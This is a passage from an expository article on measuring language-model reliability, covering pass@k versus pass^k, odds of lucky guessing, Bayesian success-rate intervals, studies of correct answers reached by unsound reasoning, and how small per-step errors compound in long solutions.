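Pass^4 would have been 44% if the model had succeeded 81.6% of the time on every task, and 81.6% if it had always passed or always failed each task. The actual figure was 56.1%, so the model was much more reliable on some tasks than on others, but its results on many tasks varied between attempts.

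Different mixtures of tasks could produce these two numbers. One model might always succeed on 46% of tasks and succeed 66% of the time on the rest, while another might always fail on 7.5% of tasks and succeed 88% of the time on the rest. A developer would want to respond differently to each, since the first model can do every task but is unreliable on about half of them, while the second lacks something it needs for a small group of tasks. Pass@4 would help to tell them apart, because it would be about 99% for the first model and 92% for the second.

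In the LOGIGEN runs, another language model played the customer and could word its messages differently each time, so the runs were not exact repeats. Some of the drop may therefore come from changes in what the customer wrote.

Ganguly and colleagues tested agents that translate a problem into formal logic and have a separate program, called a solver, check it. Before any extra training, a small model with about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) attempted 7,254 problems four times each. Its average accuracy was 85.6%. It solved 97.0% of the problems at least once (pass@4) and 64.1% all four times (pass^4), which leaves 33% that it solved between one and three times and 3% that it never solved. If every problem had had the same 85.6% chance of being solved on each attempt, pass^4 would have been only 54%.

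Even the first group will include some unstable problems, because a model that solves a problem 90% of the time gets it right in all four samples in 66% of cases. Ganguly and colleagues point out that many of the problems were multiple-choice, which helps to explain the high pass@4. Training raised pass@4 by less than 3 percentage points, to 99.8%, but raised pass^4 by nearly 28 points, to 91.7%, so most of the improvement doesn't show up in pass@4.

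### How many right answers rule out guessing?

People who attribute sporadic correctness to luck often have guessing in mind, and the chance of a lucky run is easy to calculate. If a model guesses correctly with probability r each time, the probability of at least m correct answers in n tries is

P = Σ_{j=m}^{n} C(n, j) r^j (1 − r)^(n − j)

For ten tries, blind guessing gives the following odds:

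| Correct answers out of ten | Four options | Five options |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 30 |
| At least 6 | 1 in 51 | 1 in 157 |
| At least 8 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 12,800 |
| At least 9 | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 238,000 |
| All 10 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |

The number of questions also matters. MedQA, a medical test, has 1,273 questions with five options each. Someone who guessed at random ten times on each question would be right at least five times on about 42 questions, but would almost certainly not be right nine or more times on any.

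Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models each question ten times and called a model "SURE" if it picked the same option at least nine times, whether or not that option was correct. They tested small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and medium ones, with 50 to 80 billion, on a general knowledge test with four options per question.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 79% of the questions consistently at a temperature of 0.3, 62% at 0.7, and 50% at 1.0. Its average accuracy fell only slightly, from 64.5% to 61.6%, while its accuracy on the questions it answered consistently rose from 73% to 86%. The added randomness seems to have filtered out weaker preferences. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B answered at least 94% of the questions consistently at every temperature.

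At the lowest temperature, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model consistently gave the same wrong answer on 33% of all questions. These results may not carry over to models that reason before they answer, because the researchers asked for the answer first and usually cut off the text after three tokens.

Pinhanez and colleagues say that the rule requires a model to be equivalent to one that guesses correctly 99% of the time. That reasonably describes what a model needs to pass almost every time, since one with a success rate of 0.99 gets at least nine out of ten answers right in 99.6% of tests. But passing does not prove that a model is that good, because a model with a success rate of 0.9 passes 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.8 passes 38% of the time.

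In an earlier paper, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues considered requiring ten correct answers out of ten but rejected this as excessive. In *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025), the same five researchers argue that it is a reasonable requirement for calling a model knowledgeable, because a model would need a success rate above 0.9999 to meet it reliably. In the earlier paper, they wanted to know whether users would get the same answer again, and one slip in ten may be tolerable for that purpose. In the later one, they wanted to exclude guessing from benchmark scores.

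Ten correct answers out of ten rule out blind guessing on a question with four or five options, but nine out of ten do so almost as well. Neither result rules out a fixed shortcut, and ten correct answers are far from proving a success rate of 99.99%. A model that is right 90% of the time gets all ten right in 35% of tests. Showing with 95% confidence that a success rate is at least 99% would take 299 correct answers in a row.

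Cavalin and colleagues varied the answer choices instead of repeating identical questions. They shuffled the options, replaced a wrong one with "none of the above", or offered the correct answer beside a single wrong one. This gave 26 versions of each MedQA question, including the original, and is a better test for shortcuts that depend on an option's position than repeating the same question. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 85% on the original questions to 73% when it had to get every version right. MedLlama3, a medical model, fell from 74% to 18%.

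The requirement that every answer be correct also becomes stricter with each extra try. A model with a success rate of 0.99 passes a test of ten tries 90% of the time, but a test of 26 tries only 77% of the time. Studies that use different numbers of tries therefore apply different standards, even if they all require perfect consistency.

### How precisely does a count fix the success rate?

Instead of setting a pass mark, a researcher can report the range of success rates that fit the results. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, recommend a Bayesian method, which starts with an assumption about how likely each success rate is and updates it with the data. If all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely at the start, then after c correct answers in n samples the best estimate of p is

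(c + 1) / (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. The full result is a probability distribution for p, called a Beta distribution, and its middle 95% gives an interval for p.

In the prime example, the estimate is 0.64 and the interval is almost the same as the earlier one from the usual method. For ten correct answers out of ten, the estimate is 0.92 and the interval is about 0.72 to just under 1. The estimate always stays below 1 after a perfect run, which is sensible because the next answer could be wrong.

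The starting assumption matters most when there are few samples. If a model is known to be nearly always right or nearly always wrong on a certain type of question, a success rate of 0.5 is less likely than one of 0.99. The method can use this knowledge, for example by adding results from an older version of the model. In simulations by Hariri and colleagues, a little of this earlier evidence helped to rank new models correctly, but too much hindered ranking once new data came in.

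The same calculation extends to a whole test and shows how many samples it takes to separate similar models. Hariri and colleagues simulated two models with true average accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. With 80 samples per question, the ranking was correct 84% of the time, and reaching 95% took about 199. These intervals cover only the random variation between samples on those 30 questions, so a different set of 30 could give a different result.

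Hariri and colleagues also argue that researchers should stop using pass@k to rank models. On HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, they used the ranking by average accuracy over 80 samples as the reference order. Ranking by average accuracy took an average of 44 samples per question to settle into that order, and the best version of pass@k took about 70 to match it. The comparison favours average accuracy because the reference order is based on it. In the 2026 study of 20 models, Hariri and colleagues found that the pass@2 ranking on this test still differed slightly from the reference order even with all 80 samples, which is to be expected because pass@2 measures something else. The stronger objection to pass@k is that it is noisy when there are few samples, particularly when k is close to n.

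### What five right answers out of eight can tell us

Even a precise success rate does not say what produced it. Suppose a model gets a four-option question right five times in eight. One explanation is that it has the right method but slips 10% of the time, so its success rate is 0.9. Another is that it is guessing blindly, so its success rate is 0.25. To compare them, we can divide the probability of the result under one explanation by its probability under the other, which gives the likelihood ratio:

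(0.9⁵ × 0.1³) / (0.25⁵ × 0.75³) ≈ 1.4

The result is only 1.4 times as likely if the model has the method as if it doesn't. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely before the test should now put the chance that the model has the method at 59%, up from 50%.

The picture changes if a model with the method slips more often. With slips 30% of the time, the ratio is

(0.7⁵ × 0.3³) / (0.25⁵ × 0.75³) ≈ 11

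and the chance that the model has the method rises to 92%. The data have not changed, only the assumption about how often a model with the right method fails. If critics assume that understanding allows few slips and defenders assume that it allows many, they can look at the same eight answers and reach different conclusions.

Blind guessing is also the easiest alternative explanation to reject. A model might instead rule out two of the options with a rule of thumb and choose at random between the other two, which would make it right half the time. The likelihood ratio of the explanation with 30% slips to this one is about 1.2, so the result hardly favours either.

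More samples would help to separate a rate of 0.7 from a rate of 0.5. With 50 correct answers out of 80, the ratio between the two would rise to about 4.5. The ratio for the method with 10% slips against blind guessing would rise to about 37, but that would be misleading, because a model that slips 10% of the time should get about 72 right. A high ratio may only mean that one explanation fits the data less poorly than another.

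If two explanations predict the same success rate, measuring that rate over more samples can't show which is right. A model that slips 30% of the time and a model that picks up a misleading cue 30% of the time will both settle at a success rate of 70%. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at other evidence, such as which wrong answers the model gives or what happens when the question changes.

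### Separating repeats from rewordings

Many tests ask several variants of a question, so their results mix two kinds of inconsistency. A model may give different answers to one wording, or it may handle one wording better than another. If the model has success rate p_v on variant v, and p̄ is the average over the variants, the total variance splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_v(1 − p_v) + average of (p_v − p̄)²

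The first part on the right is the variance within a single wording, and the second is the variance between wordings.

Suppose a question has three wordings. One model is always right on two of them and always wrong on the third, so its success rates are 1, 1 and 0. Another has a success rate of 2/3 on each. Both average 2/3 and have a total variance of 2/9, or about 0.22, but the variance comes entirely from differences between wordings for the first model and entirely from differences between repeated samples of the same wording for the second.

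| Success rates on three variants | Average | Variance within wordings | Variance between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0 |

Success rates of 1, 1 and 0 on the three variants fit a fixed shortcut, while a rate of 2/3 on each fits a general method carried out unreliably. Three variants are not enough to prove either explanation, since the same shortcut might happen to work on all three.

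A researcher needs several samples of each variant to make this split. With only one sample, both models could produce two right answers and one wrong one. Even with four samples per variant, the measured rates would vary by chance around a steady 2/3, with a variance of about 0.06. The researcher has to subtract this variance before concluding that wording made a difference. Error incoherence, a related measure, separates the part of a model's error that varies between samples from the part that stays the same.

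Rabanser and colleagues measured the effects of repetition and rewording separately. They ran each task five times unchanged. They also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, then divided accuracy on the rewordings by accuracy on the originals, capping the score at 1. Models differed widely on this measure. Many coped well when the researchers made software tools fail but did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. The ratio can miss some sensitivity to wording, because a model that does better on some reworded tasks and worse on others may have the same overall accuracy.

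Cavalin and colleagues counted only one answer to each version of a question. When MedLlama3 failed to get all the versions right, their method therefore cannot show whether the layout of the options caused the failure or the answer would have changed even with the same layout.

Pooling answers can also exaggerate the effect of rewording because a larger set of answers is more likely to include both right and wrong ones. In *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) wanted more training questions on which a model gives both right and wrong answers. For each question, they pooled eight answers to the original wording with eight to each of three rewordings, making 32 in all. The share of questions with all answers right or all wrong was 18.6% lower for one small model than with the original eight answers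 alone, and 13.8% lower for another.

Le and colleagues attribute the change to the rewordings, which make a question easier or harder for the model. But some of it must come from having four times as many answers. If a model is right 90% of the time on every wording, all eight answers will be correct 43% of the time, but all 32 only 3% of the time. Comparing the 32 pooled answers with 32 answers to the original wording would show how much the rewordings contributed.

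## Are occasional correct answers reached by sound reasoning or by luck?

Researchers can test for luck by reading the reasoning a model writes before its correct answers, and several groups have done so. The reasoning should contain mistakes, gaps or nonsense if the answers are luck, and should be sound if the model has a method that it carries out unreliably. A correct answer that its reasoning does not support is a lucky success, which most papers call a false positive.

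### Ten thousand tries at each problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how much repeated sampling could improve weak models' results. The models included Pythia-160M, which is open and about a fiftieth the size of Llama-3-8B. On 128 problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems, it solved 0.27% with one try per problem and produced at least one correct answer on 57% with 10,000 tries per problem.

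Occasional correct answers could mean that small models know far more than their scores suggest. Brown and colleagues checked some reasoning, but it came from a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on easier problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They found valid reasoning behind 96 of 105 correct answers. Three of the other nine were for a problem whose official answer was wrong, so they counted as correct only because the model had made the same mistake as the answer key.

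*Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia models with a baseline that ignores the question. Because a small number of answers recur often in MATH, the baseline simply guesses the k most common answers to the training problems. It beat every Pythia model, including one with 12 billion parameters.

They then read ten of Pythia-12B's correct solutions and found that nine made no sense. In one problem, Josh and Mike live 13 miles apart and cycle towards each other. Josh rides for twice as long as Mike at four-fifths of Mike's speed, and the question is how far Mike has gone when they meet (5 miles). Pythia's solution gave Josh's distance as 2 × 5 = 10 miles and Mike's as 4x miles, so 10 = 4x and x = 5. In fact Josh rode 8 miles, and 10 = 4x would make x equal to 2.5.

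The comparison puts Pythia at a slight disadvantage, because the list never repeats a guess and a model often does. But other evidence points to guessing. All the Pythia models failed every problem in CodeContests, a set of programming problems, even with 10,000 tries each. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. A working program is also much harder to write by accident than a common number is to guess.

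Guessing can inflate the scores of stronger models too. With 1,000 tries per problem, Llama-3-70B got at least one right answer on 97% of the MATH problems. Guessing only from the list of common answers reached 73%, and ten answers from the model followed by 990 from the list reached 91%. Yona and colleagues suggest that models either know an answer or do little better than informed guessing. Their figures fit that idea but do not prove it, since they did not read the Llama solutions that turned up only after hundreds of tries.

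Some rare successes cannot rest on an invalid argument, because the argument is itself the answer. Brown and colleagues also asked models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Here too, models solved more problems when they had more tries, and with enough tries Llama-3-8B-Instruct did better than GPT-4o did with one. A model might still find a short, valid proof by trial and error.

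A benchmark's tests can also make a model look inconsistent. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software repairs, had tests that could pass a program on one run and fail the same program on the next.

### Six ways to be right for the wrong reason

Pythia is a very weak model, so its nonsense is weak evidence about models that can solve some competition problems with sound reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied one such model, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters that they had trained by rewarding correct final answers. Four people with training in advanced mathematics read its solutions to problems from four tests, four per problem. They judged the reasoning unsound in 152 (38%) of the 403 solutions that reached the correct answer.

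The researchers sorted the flaws into six kinds:

| Kind of flaw | What the model does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected conditions | Uses a rule without checking that it applies | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Uses an invalid method that happens to give the right number | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests a few cases and asserts a rule for all of them | Tries n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares that n² + n is always even | 21 |
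| Miracle step | Writes the right result after confused or invalid steps that do not lead to it | Suddenly writes x = 1003 | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes something unproved that turns out to be true | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
| Harmless error | Makes a mistake that does not affect the answer | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

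Only some of these cases are luck in the ordinary sense. A student who forgets to rule out x = 0 has a working method but skipped a check. Neglected conditions and harmless errors make up 49 of the 131 cases (37%). Numerical coincidences and miracle steps, where the working gives no reason to expect the right answer, make up 43 (33%). Overgeneralizations and unverified assumptions fall between these two groups. For example, spotting a pattern in three examples is a reasonable way to find an answer, but it doesn't prove the answer is right.

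A question's answer format can make correct answers by luck more likely. In one case, the correct probability was 7/22 and the model's faulty method gave 9/20, but the question asked for the numerator plus the denominator, which is 29 for both. Imran and Bulathwela found the same kind of accident among pupils.

Unsound solutions were more common on harder tests. Mang and colleagues had people check solutions that reached the correct answer, both from this model and from a second version they had trained to reason more carefully. For the two models combined, the checkers rejected 14% of these solutions on MATH, 41% on the AIME competition, 45% on the AMC competition and 53% on a set of olympiad problems.

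### Can a model recall an answer it cannot derive?

Miracle steps are the hardest of these flaws to explain. In one solution, the model set up a wrong equation, solved it to get x = −827, and wrote the correct answer, x = 73, on the next line. Mang and colleagues suspected that the model had the answer before it began to reason.

To test this, they made the model give a final answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test. They included it for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of flaw.

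Blind guessing cannot explain this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. Most of the problems were not easy either. On the competition-level tests, the model solved fewer than one in five on the first try, even with written reasoning. Its candidate answers also differed from problem to problem and covered a wide range, so it was not just offering common small numbers. Mang and colleagues conclude that the model had probably memorized some answers from its training data, and that it could jump to a remembered answer when a derivation went wrong.

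They acknowledge that this link is a correlation. The comparison also leaves out problems the model solved soundly. If the correct answer appeared among the candidates just as often for those problems, a high figure for miracle steps would not be evidence of memory in particular.

The model may also have done some of the work without writing it down, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it adds two numbers. It might have narrowed down the answer before writing anything. A skipped step in the written answer would then be a gap in the explanation, but not necessarily in the method. The 64-candidate test cannot distinguish unwritten work from memory, because both would put the right answer on the list.

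### Counting only sound solutions

Lucky guesses can raise pass@k even on questions with many possible answers, if k is large enough. A program that picked AIME answers at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1% but a pass@1024 of 64%.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed CoT-Pass@K to fix this. It is the probability that at least one of K samples has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. If D of G samples meet both conditions, the estimate for a question is

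CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

CoT-Pass@K is estimated in the same way as the usual pass@k, but with D, the number of correct answers reached by sound reasoning, in place of the number of correct answers. Suppose a model gets 3 of 20 samples right, but only one of the three has sound reasoning. Its pass@4 is 0.51 and its CoT-Pass@4 is 0.20. If none of the three has sound reasoning, CoT-Pass@K is zero for every K.

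Wen and colleagues wanted to settle a dispute about reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which samples several answers from a model and makes those that pass an automatic check more likely. Other researchers had found that trained models do better when given one try, but that the original "base" models catch up and sometimes overtake them when given many tries. These researchers took this as a sign that training only makes a model find its existing solutions more often.

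The comparison was between Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained in this way, on five tests. With ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up as before. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even with 1,024 tries. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data was collected, so the model could not have memorized the answers. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, training made less difference because the base model could already solve the problems soundly within a few tries. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

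In one of the base model's lucky successes, two mistakes cancelled out. The question asks for the largest number that is always below the square of one diagonal of a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square, which would give 960. It then misplaced a corner, which halved the result to 480, the correct answer.

There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues used another model to judge the reasoning. The judge had only 8 billion parameters, a quarter as many as the models it was marking. It marked each solution three times, and the researchers reported results for solutions that passed at least once, at least twice, or all three times. If a judge wrongly passed 20% of flawed solutions at random, fewer than 1% would pass all three times. But a judge that can't recognize a mistake may miss it on every attempt, so the real protection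 is weaker. The researchers checked the judge's verdicts by hand only on some of the hardest problems.

A judge can also be too strict. Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and it flagged 295 of the 304 solutions that their human checkers had rejected. It also flagged 93 that the checkers had accepted, almost a quarter of everything it flagged. On AIME 2024, given 1,024 tries per problem, their small Qwen3 model produced a solution that the judge accepted for 26.7% of problems, about 31 percentage points below its ordinary pass@1024. Some of that gap must come from sound solutions that the judge rejected.

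Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, instead used human checkers to judge whether each solution was sound. The checkers ignored small errors that did not affect the answer, so the correct answers they marked as unsound were closer to what most people would call lucky. The study tested general Llama models and Qwen models trained for mathematics. Drawing more samples did not close the gap between the share of correct answers and the share of sound solutions, even when a separate scoring model picked the best sample.

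The gap was largest for pass@k. Harder tests again had a higher share of correct answers reached by luck. Training mattered more than size. On AIME, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower share of lucky answers than a general model with 70 billion, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors. Wang and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering, which are now the norm.

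### Do the best models still get lucky?

Mang and colleagues put together a set of 32 problems on which their small model had been right at least once in 32 tries but never with sound reasoning. They then gave each problem once to four much stronger models, and people checked the results:

| Model | Correct answers | Unsound | Share unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
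| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

The researchers chose problems that are easy to get right with bad reasoning, so these figures do not show how often the models get lucky in general. Most of the correct answers were still soundly reasoned, so one model may solve a problem only by luck while another solves it with sound reasoning. The flaws the researchers describe also tend to be missing checks. In one solution, GPT-5 did not check whether a denominator could be zero. On another problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 identified an apparent repeating pattern in a sequence but did not prove it. The figure for o4-mini may be too high because the model wrote so little that the checkers sometimes could not tell whether its method was valid.

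Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* that newer models reach correct answers by luck much less often. They gave 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving out multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder. The models were correct in 154 of 237 attempts, and 24 of those 154 solutions contained a reasoning error.

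In 22 of the 24 correct solutions that contained an error, the error did not undermine the answer. Eight were errors the model made while exploring an idea or corrected before the end, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in arithmetic or algebra that did not affect the result the question asked for. Only two solutions, or 1.3% of all the correct ones, lacked a valid argument.

One of these was about a mute on the bridge of a violin. The question asked which properties of the sound would change and whether the last one would go up or down. The model answered "down" because the sound would be weaker. The property was a resonance frequency, which the mute's added weight also lowers, so the answer was right. The other question asked how many values in a series were below 14. The model wrongly argued that the values above zero came in identical pairs. The two that mattered were about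 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was correct.

Part of the difference between this study and Mang's comes from how they define an error. Mang and colleagues counted a plausible claim as an error if the model had failed to prove it, but Yeadon and colleagues did not. Several of the flaws in the 32-problem test might not have counted as errors under the looser rule. The people and models that labelled the physics solutions also had the correct answers, which may have led them to overlook subtle mistakes.

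The physics models answered each question only once, so we cannot tell which of the 154 correct answers they would have repeated. But they were wrong on 35% of attempts, so the questions were not easy for them. Only two of the 154 correct answers lacked a valid argument, and we would expect more if luck produced most correct answers near the limit of a model's ability.

Yeadon and colleagues also asked eight models to look for mistakes in the solutions. On average, the models flagged only about half of the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers, and telling them the correct answer did not help. Models seem inclined to accept the working when a solution's answer matches the one they were given.

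With that caution, *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports similar results for mathematics. A panel of models examined solutions by Nemotron 3 Super, which answered 80% of AIME 2026 questions correctly on average over 64 tries. The panel found an average of 0.17 fatal errors in solutions with right answers and 2.31 in those with wrong answers. By the panel's count, then, at most 17% of the solutions with right answers contained a fatal error, and fewer if some contained several.

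### Right answers from unintended rules

A correct answer can also come from a rule that fits the examples but isn't the intended one. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) studied this with ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked models to state their rules as well as give their answers.

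In one puzzle, the solver has to identify the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 listed the colours that appeared least often, sorted them by the numbers that stood for them in the text, and chose the second. That gave the right answer, but the numbers were arbitrary labels, so the rule would fail if someone relabelled the colours.

When the researchers gave o3 the puzzles as text, about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was unintended or wrong. The figure was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4. For people it was about 7%, although another 19% of their correct answers had no rule that the researchers could classify. People saw the puzzles as pictures, so they had no numbers to misread.

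Most of these answers were not luck. The 27% for o3 includes 21% with rules that fitted every example and only 6% with rules that did not. An unintended rule that fits every example is a shortcut, and a solver that always used it would give the same answer every time.

But the models did not always use the same rule for the same puzzle. Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the puzzle grids three times with each model, and the type of rule (intended, unintended or wrong) stayed the same across all three runs only 54% to 56% of the time. Yet o3's answers were either all correct or all incorrect on 81% of the grids. On roughly a quarter of the grids or more, then, o3 must have changed the type of rule without changing whether its answer was correct. A model can therefore answer correctly every time while switching between a good method and a shortcut.

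### How much luck should we expect at a given success rate?

If luck explains sporadic correctness, sound reasoning should become rarer as the success rate falls. Brown and colleagues provide a direct test, because they sorted the 105 Llama-3-8B solutions by how often the model solved each problem. Leaving out the three from the problem with the wrong official answer, the results were:

| Success rate on the problem | Solutions checked | Sound | Unsound |
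|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Most of the model's correct answers had valid reasoning, even on problems it usually got wrong. The first row covers only four problems, so the true share of sound solutions there could be well below 11 in 12. But the table does not fit the idea that a model with a low success rate is merely guessing.

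A simple calculation shows why Pythia can be so different. Suppose that a sound attempt always gives the right answer, and that an unsound attempt still hits on it with probability g. If the overall success rate is p, then

lucky share of correct answers = g(1 − p) / (p(1 − g))

The table gives this share for three values of g. A dash means the success rate would be lower than luck alone would produce.

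| Success rate | g = 1% | g = 10% | g = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49% | – | – |
| 10% | 9% | 100% | – |
| 30% | 2% | 26% | 78% |
| 50% | 1% | 11% | 33% |
| 80% | 0.3% | 3% | 8% |

The share of correct answers that come from luck depends on how far the success rate is above g, the rate at which a bad attempt succeeds. A model that is right 30% of the time on a question with four options (g = 25%) gets most of its correct answers by luck. If a bad attempt succeeded only 1% of the time, almost none of them would be luck. Pythia-160M's average of 0.27% on MATH is low enough that common answers at the end of meaningless working could account for most of it.

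g is hard to measure. Memorized answers and shortcuts can raise it far above the rate of blind guessing, as they may have done for the small Qwen3 model. It also varies between questions, because the numbers in some questions allow a bad method to give the right answer. And a high success rate does not rule out bad reasoning. After Wen and colleagues trained their own model, it answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet their judge still found flawed reasoning in a substantial share of the solutions.

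Occasional correct answers are therefore mostly luck when a model succeeds about as often as it would with unsound reasoning. This is true of very weak models on questions with short, common answers, and of any model that does little better than chance on a multiple-choice question. The results are mixed for small and medium-sized models on competition mathematics. On the hardest tests, up to about half of their correct answers come with unsound reasoning, though many of the flaws are missing checks. When models can already solve problems of the same kind, as Llama-3-8B can with school word problems and the leading models of 2026 can with hard physics, most of their correct answers have valid reasoning. For Llama-3-8B, this was true even of problems it got wrong nine times out of ten.

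## Can a model that has the right method still fail some of the time?

When the leading models answer hard problems correctly, their reasoning is usually sound, yet they still get many hard problems wrong. One explanation is that a model has a sound method but makes mistakes carrying it out.

Linguists and psychologists describe this as a difference between competence and performance, terms Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1960s. Competence is what a speaker knows about a language, and performance is what the speaker says, which also depends on memory and attention. Someone who knows the grammar can still lose track of a long sentence and end it with the wrong verb form.

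If the distinction between competence and performance applies to models, a model's competence is the method it has, and its performance is what it writes on one attempt. Nobody can observe competence directly, so a defender could blame every wrong answer on performance, and no result would count against the model. The distinction is therefore useful only if slips in applying a known method leave different evidence from not knowing the method. Slips should be more common in longer work, and a model that slipped should often succeed when it tries again from the same point.

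### How small slips add up

Suppose a solution has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability s, and any wrong step spoils the answer. If the mistakes are independent of each other, the success rate is

p = sⁿ

With 50 steps and s = 0.99, this gives 0.605, or about 61%.

A question can be unstable even when the model's method is completely sound. For example, a model could answer the earlier question of how many prime numbers lie between 50 and 100 by deciding whether each of the 50 numbers from 51 to 100 is prime. If it judges each number correctly 99% of the time, it will make no mistakes in 61% of attempts. In another 2% or so, it will miss one prime and wrongly count one other number, so the total will still be right. In the earlier example, the model was right in 13 of 20 samples, and its wrong answers were 9 and 11, the totals that a single mistake would produce.

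| Steps | 95% reliable per step | 99% reliable per step | 99.9% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 200 | under 0.01% | 13% | 82% |

To get a 50-step question right 99% of the time, a model can make only about one mistake in 5,000 steps. So even a model that understands the right method needs nearly perfect execution to answer such a question correctly every time.

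Real solutions break both of the calculation's assumptions. A wrong step does not always spoil the answer, because the model may correct it later. If a model that is 99% reliable per step corrects half of its mistakes, its success rate over 50 steps rises from 61% to 78%. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) allows for this by labelling each step of an agent's run separately, so a run can contain an error and still succeed if a later step makes up for it.

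Mistakes may also come in clusters. The same study measures this with a "stickiness ratio", the chance of an error after a wrong step divided by the chance after a correct one. Independent mistakes would give a ratio of 1. Clustering can greatly change how many attempts are free of errors. If 1% of steps are wrong but the errors come in runs of five, a new run starts only about once in 500 steps, and about 90% of 50-step attempts will contain no errors.

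Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, sketch how clusters could arise. An early mistake stays in the text that the model reads before each new step, so it may make later mistakes more likely. In their formula, the chance of failure at step t is

q_t ≈ q(1 + c)^(t − 1)

where q is the chance of failure when everything before it is correct, and c is how strongly earlier errors affect later steps. With q at 1% and c at 0.02, the chance of failure would be 2.6% by step 50. They offer this only as an intuition and have not fitted it to data.

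### Mistakes that retries can fix

A model might also fail because it simply can't do one of the steps. Liu and colleagues separate this from random error. Suppose the model can never do a particular step in a share f of cases, and in the rest it fails each attempt with probability ε. The share of cases in which all R attempts fail is then

F(R) = f + (1 − f)ε^R

More attempts shrink the second part towards zero but leave f unchanged. The table compares two models that both fail 60% of the time on the first attempt. The first can do the step in every case but fails 60% of attempts at random. The second cannot do the step at all in 20% of cases and fails half of its attempts in the other 80%.

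| Attempts | Still unsolved, random failure only | Still unsolved, 20% permanent failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 5 | 8% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 20% |
| 20 | under 0.01% | 20% |

One attempt per case cannot distinguish these models, but ten can.

Liu and colleagues had eight models repeatedly give whole answers to addition and multiplication problems. The numbers had one to ten digits and were written in either ordinary base 10 or base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. For each combination of base, operation and length, each model tried 50 problems 32 times each.

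The smallest model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 8% of the three-digit additions in base 7 on the first try and 98% within 32 tries. The second figure is close to the 93% we would expect if the model had an 8% chance on every problem each time it tried. If the 8% had come from a few problems it could always solve, more tries would not have helped. Blind guessing is also implausible, because two three-digit numbers in base 7 can have hundreds of different sums.

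The same model never solved a base 7 multiplication with seven or more digits. It failed all 6,400 attempts across 200 problems, so its average success rate on them is almost certainly below 0.1%. But a model that solves no problems on the first try can still solve some with more tries. The 7-billion-parameter version solved none of the four-digit base 7 multiplications on the first try but 26% of them within 32 tries. The 14-billion version solved 14% of the six-digit ones on the first try and 84% within 32.

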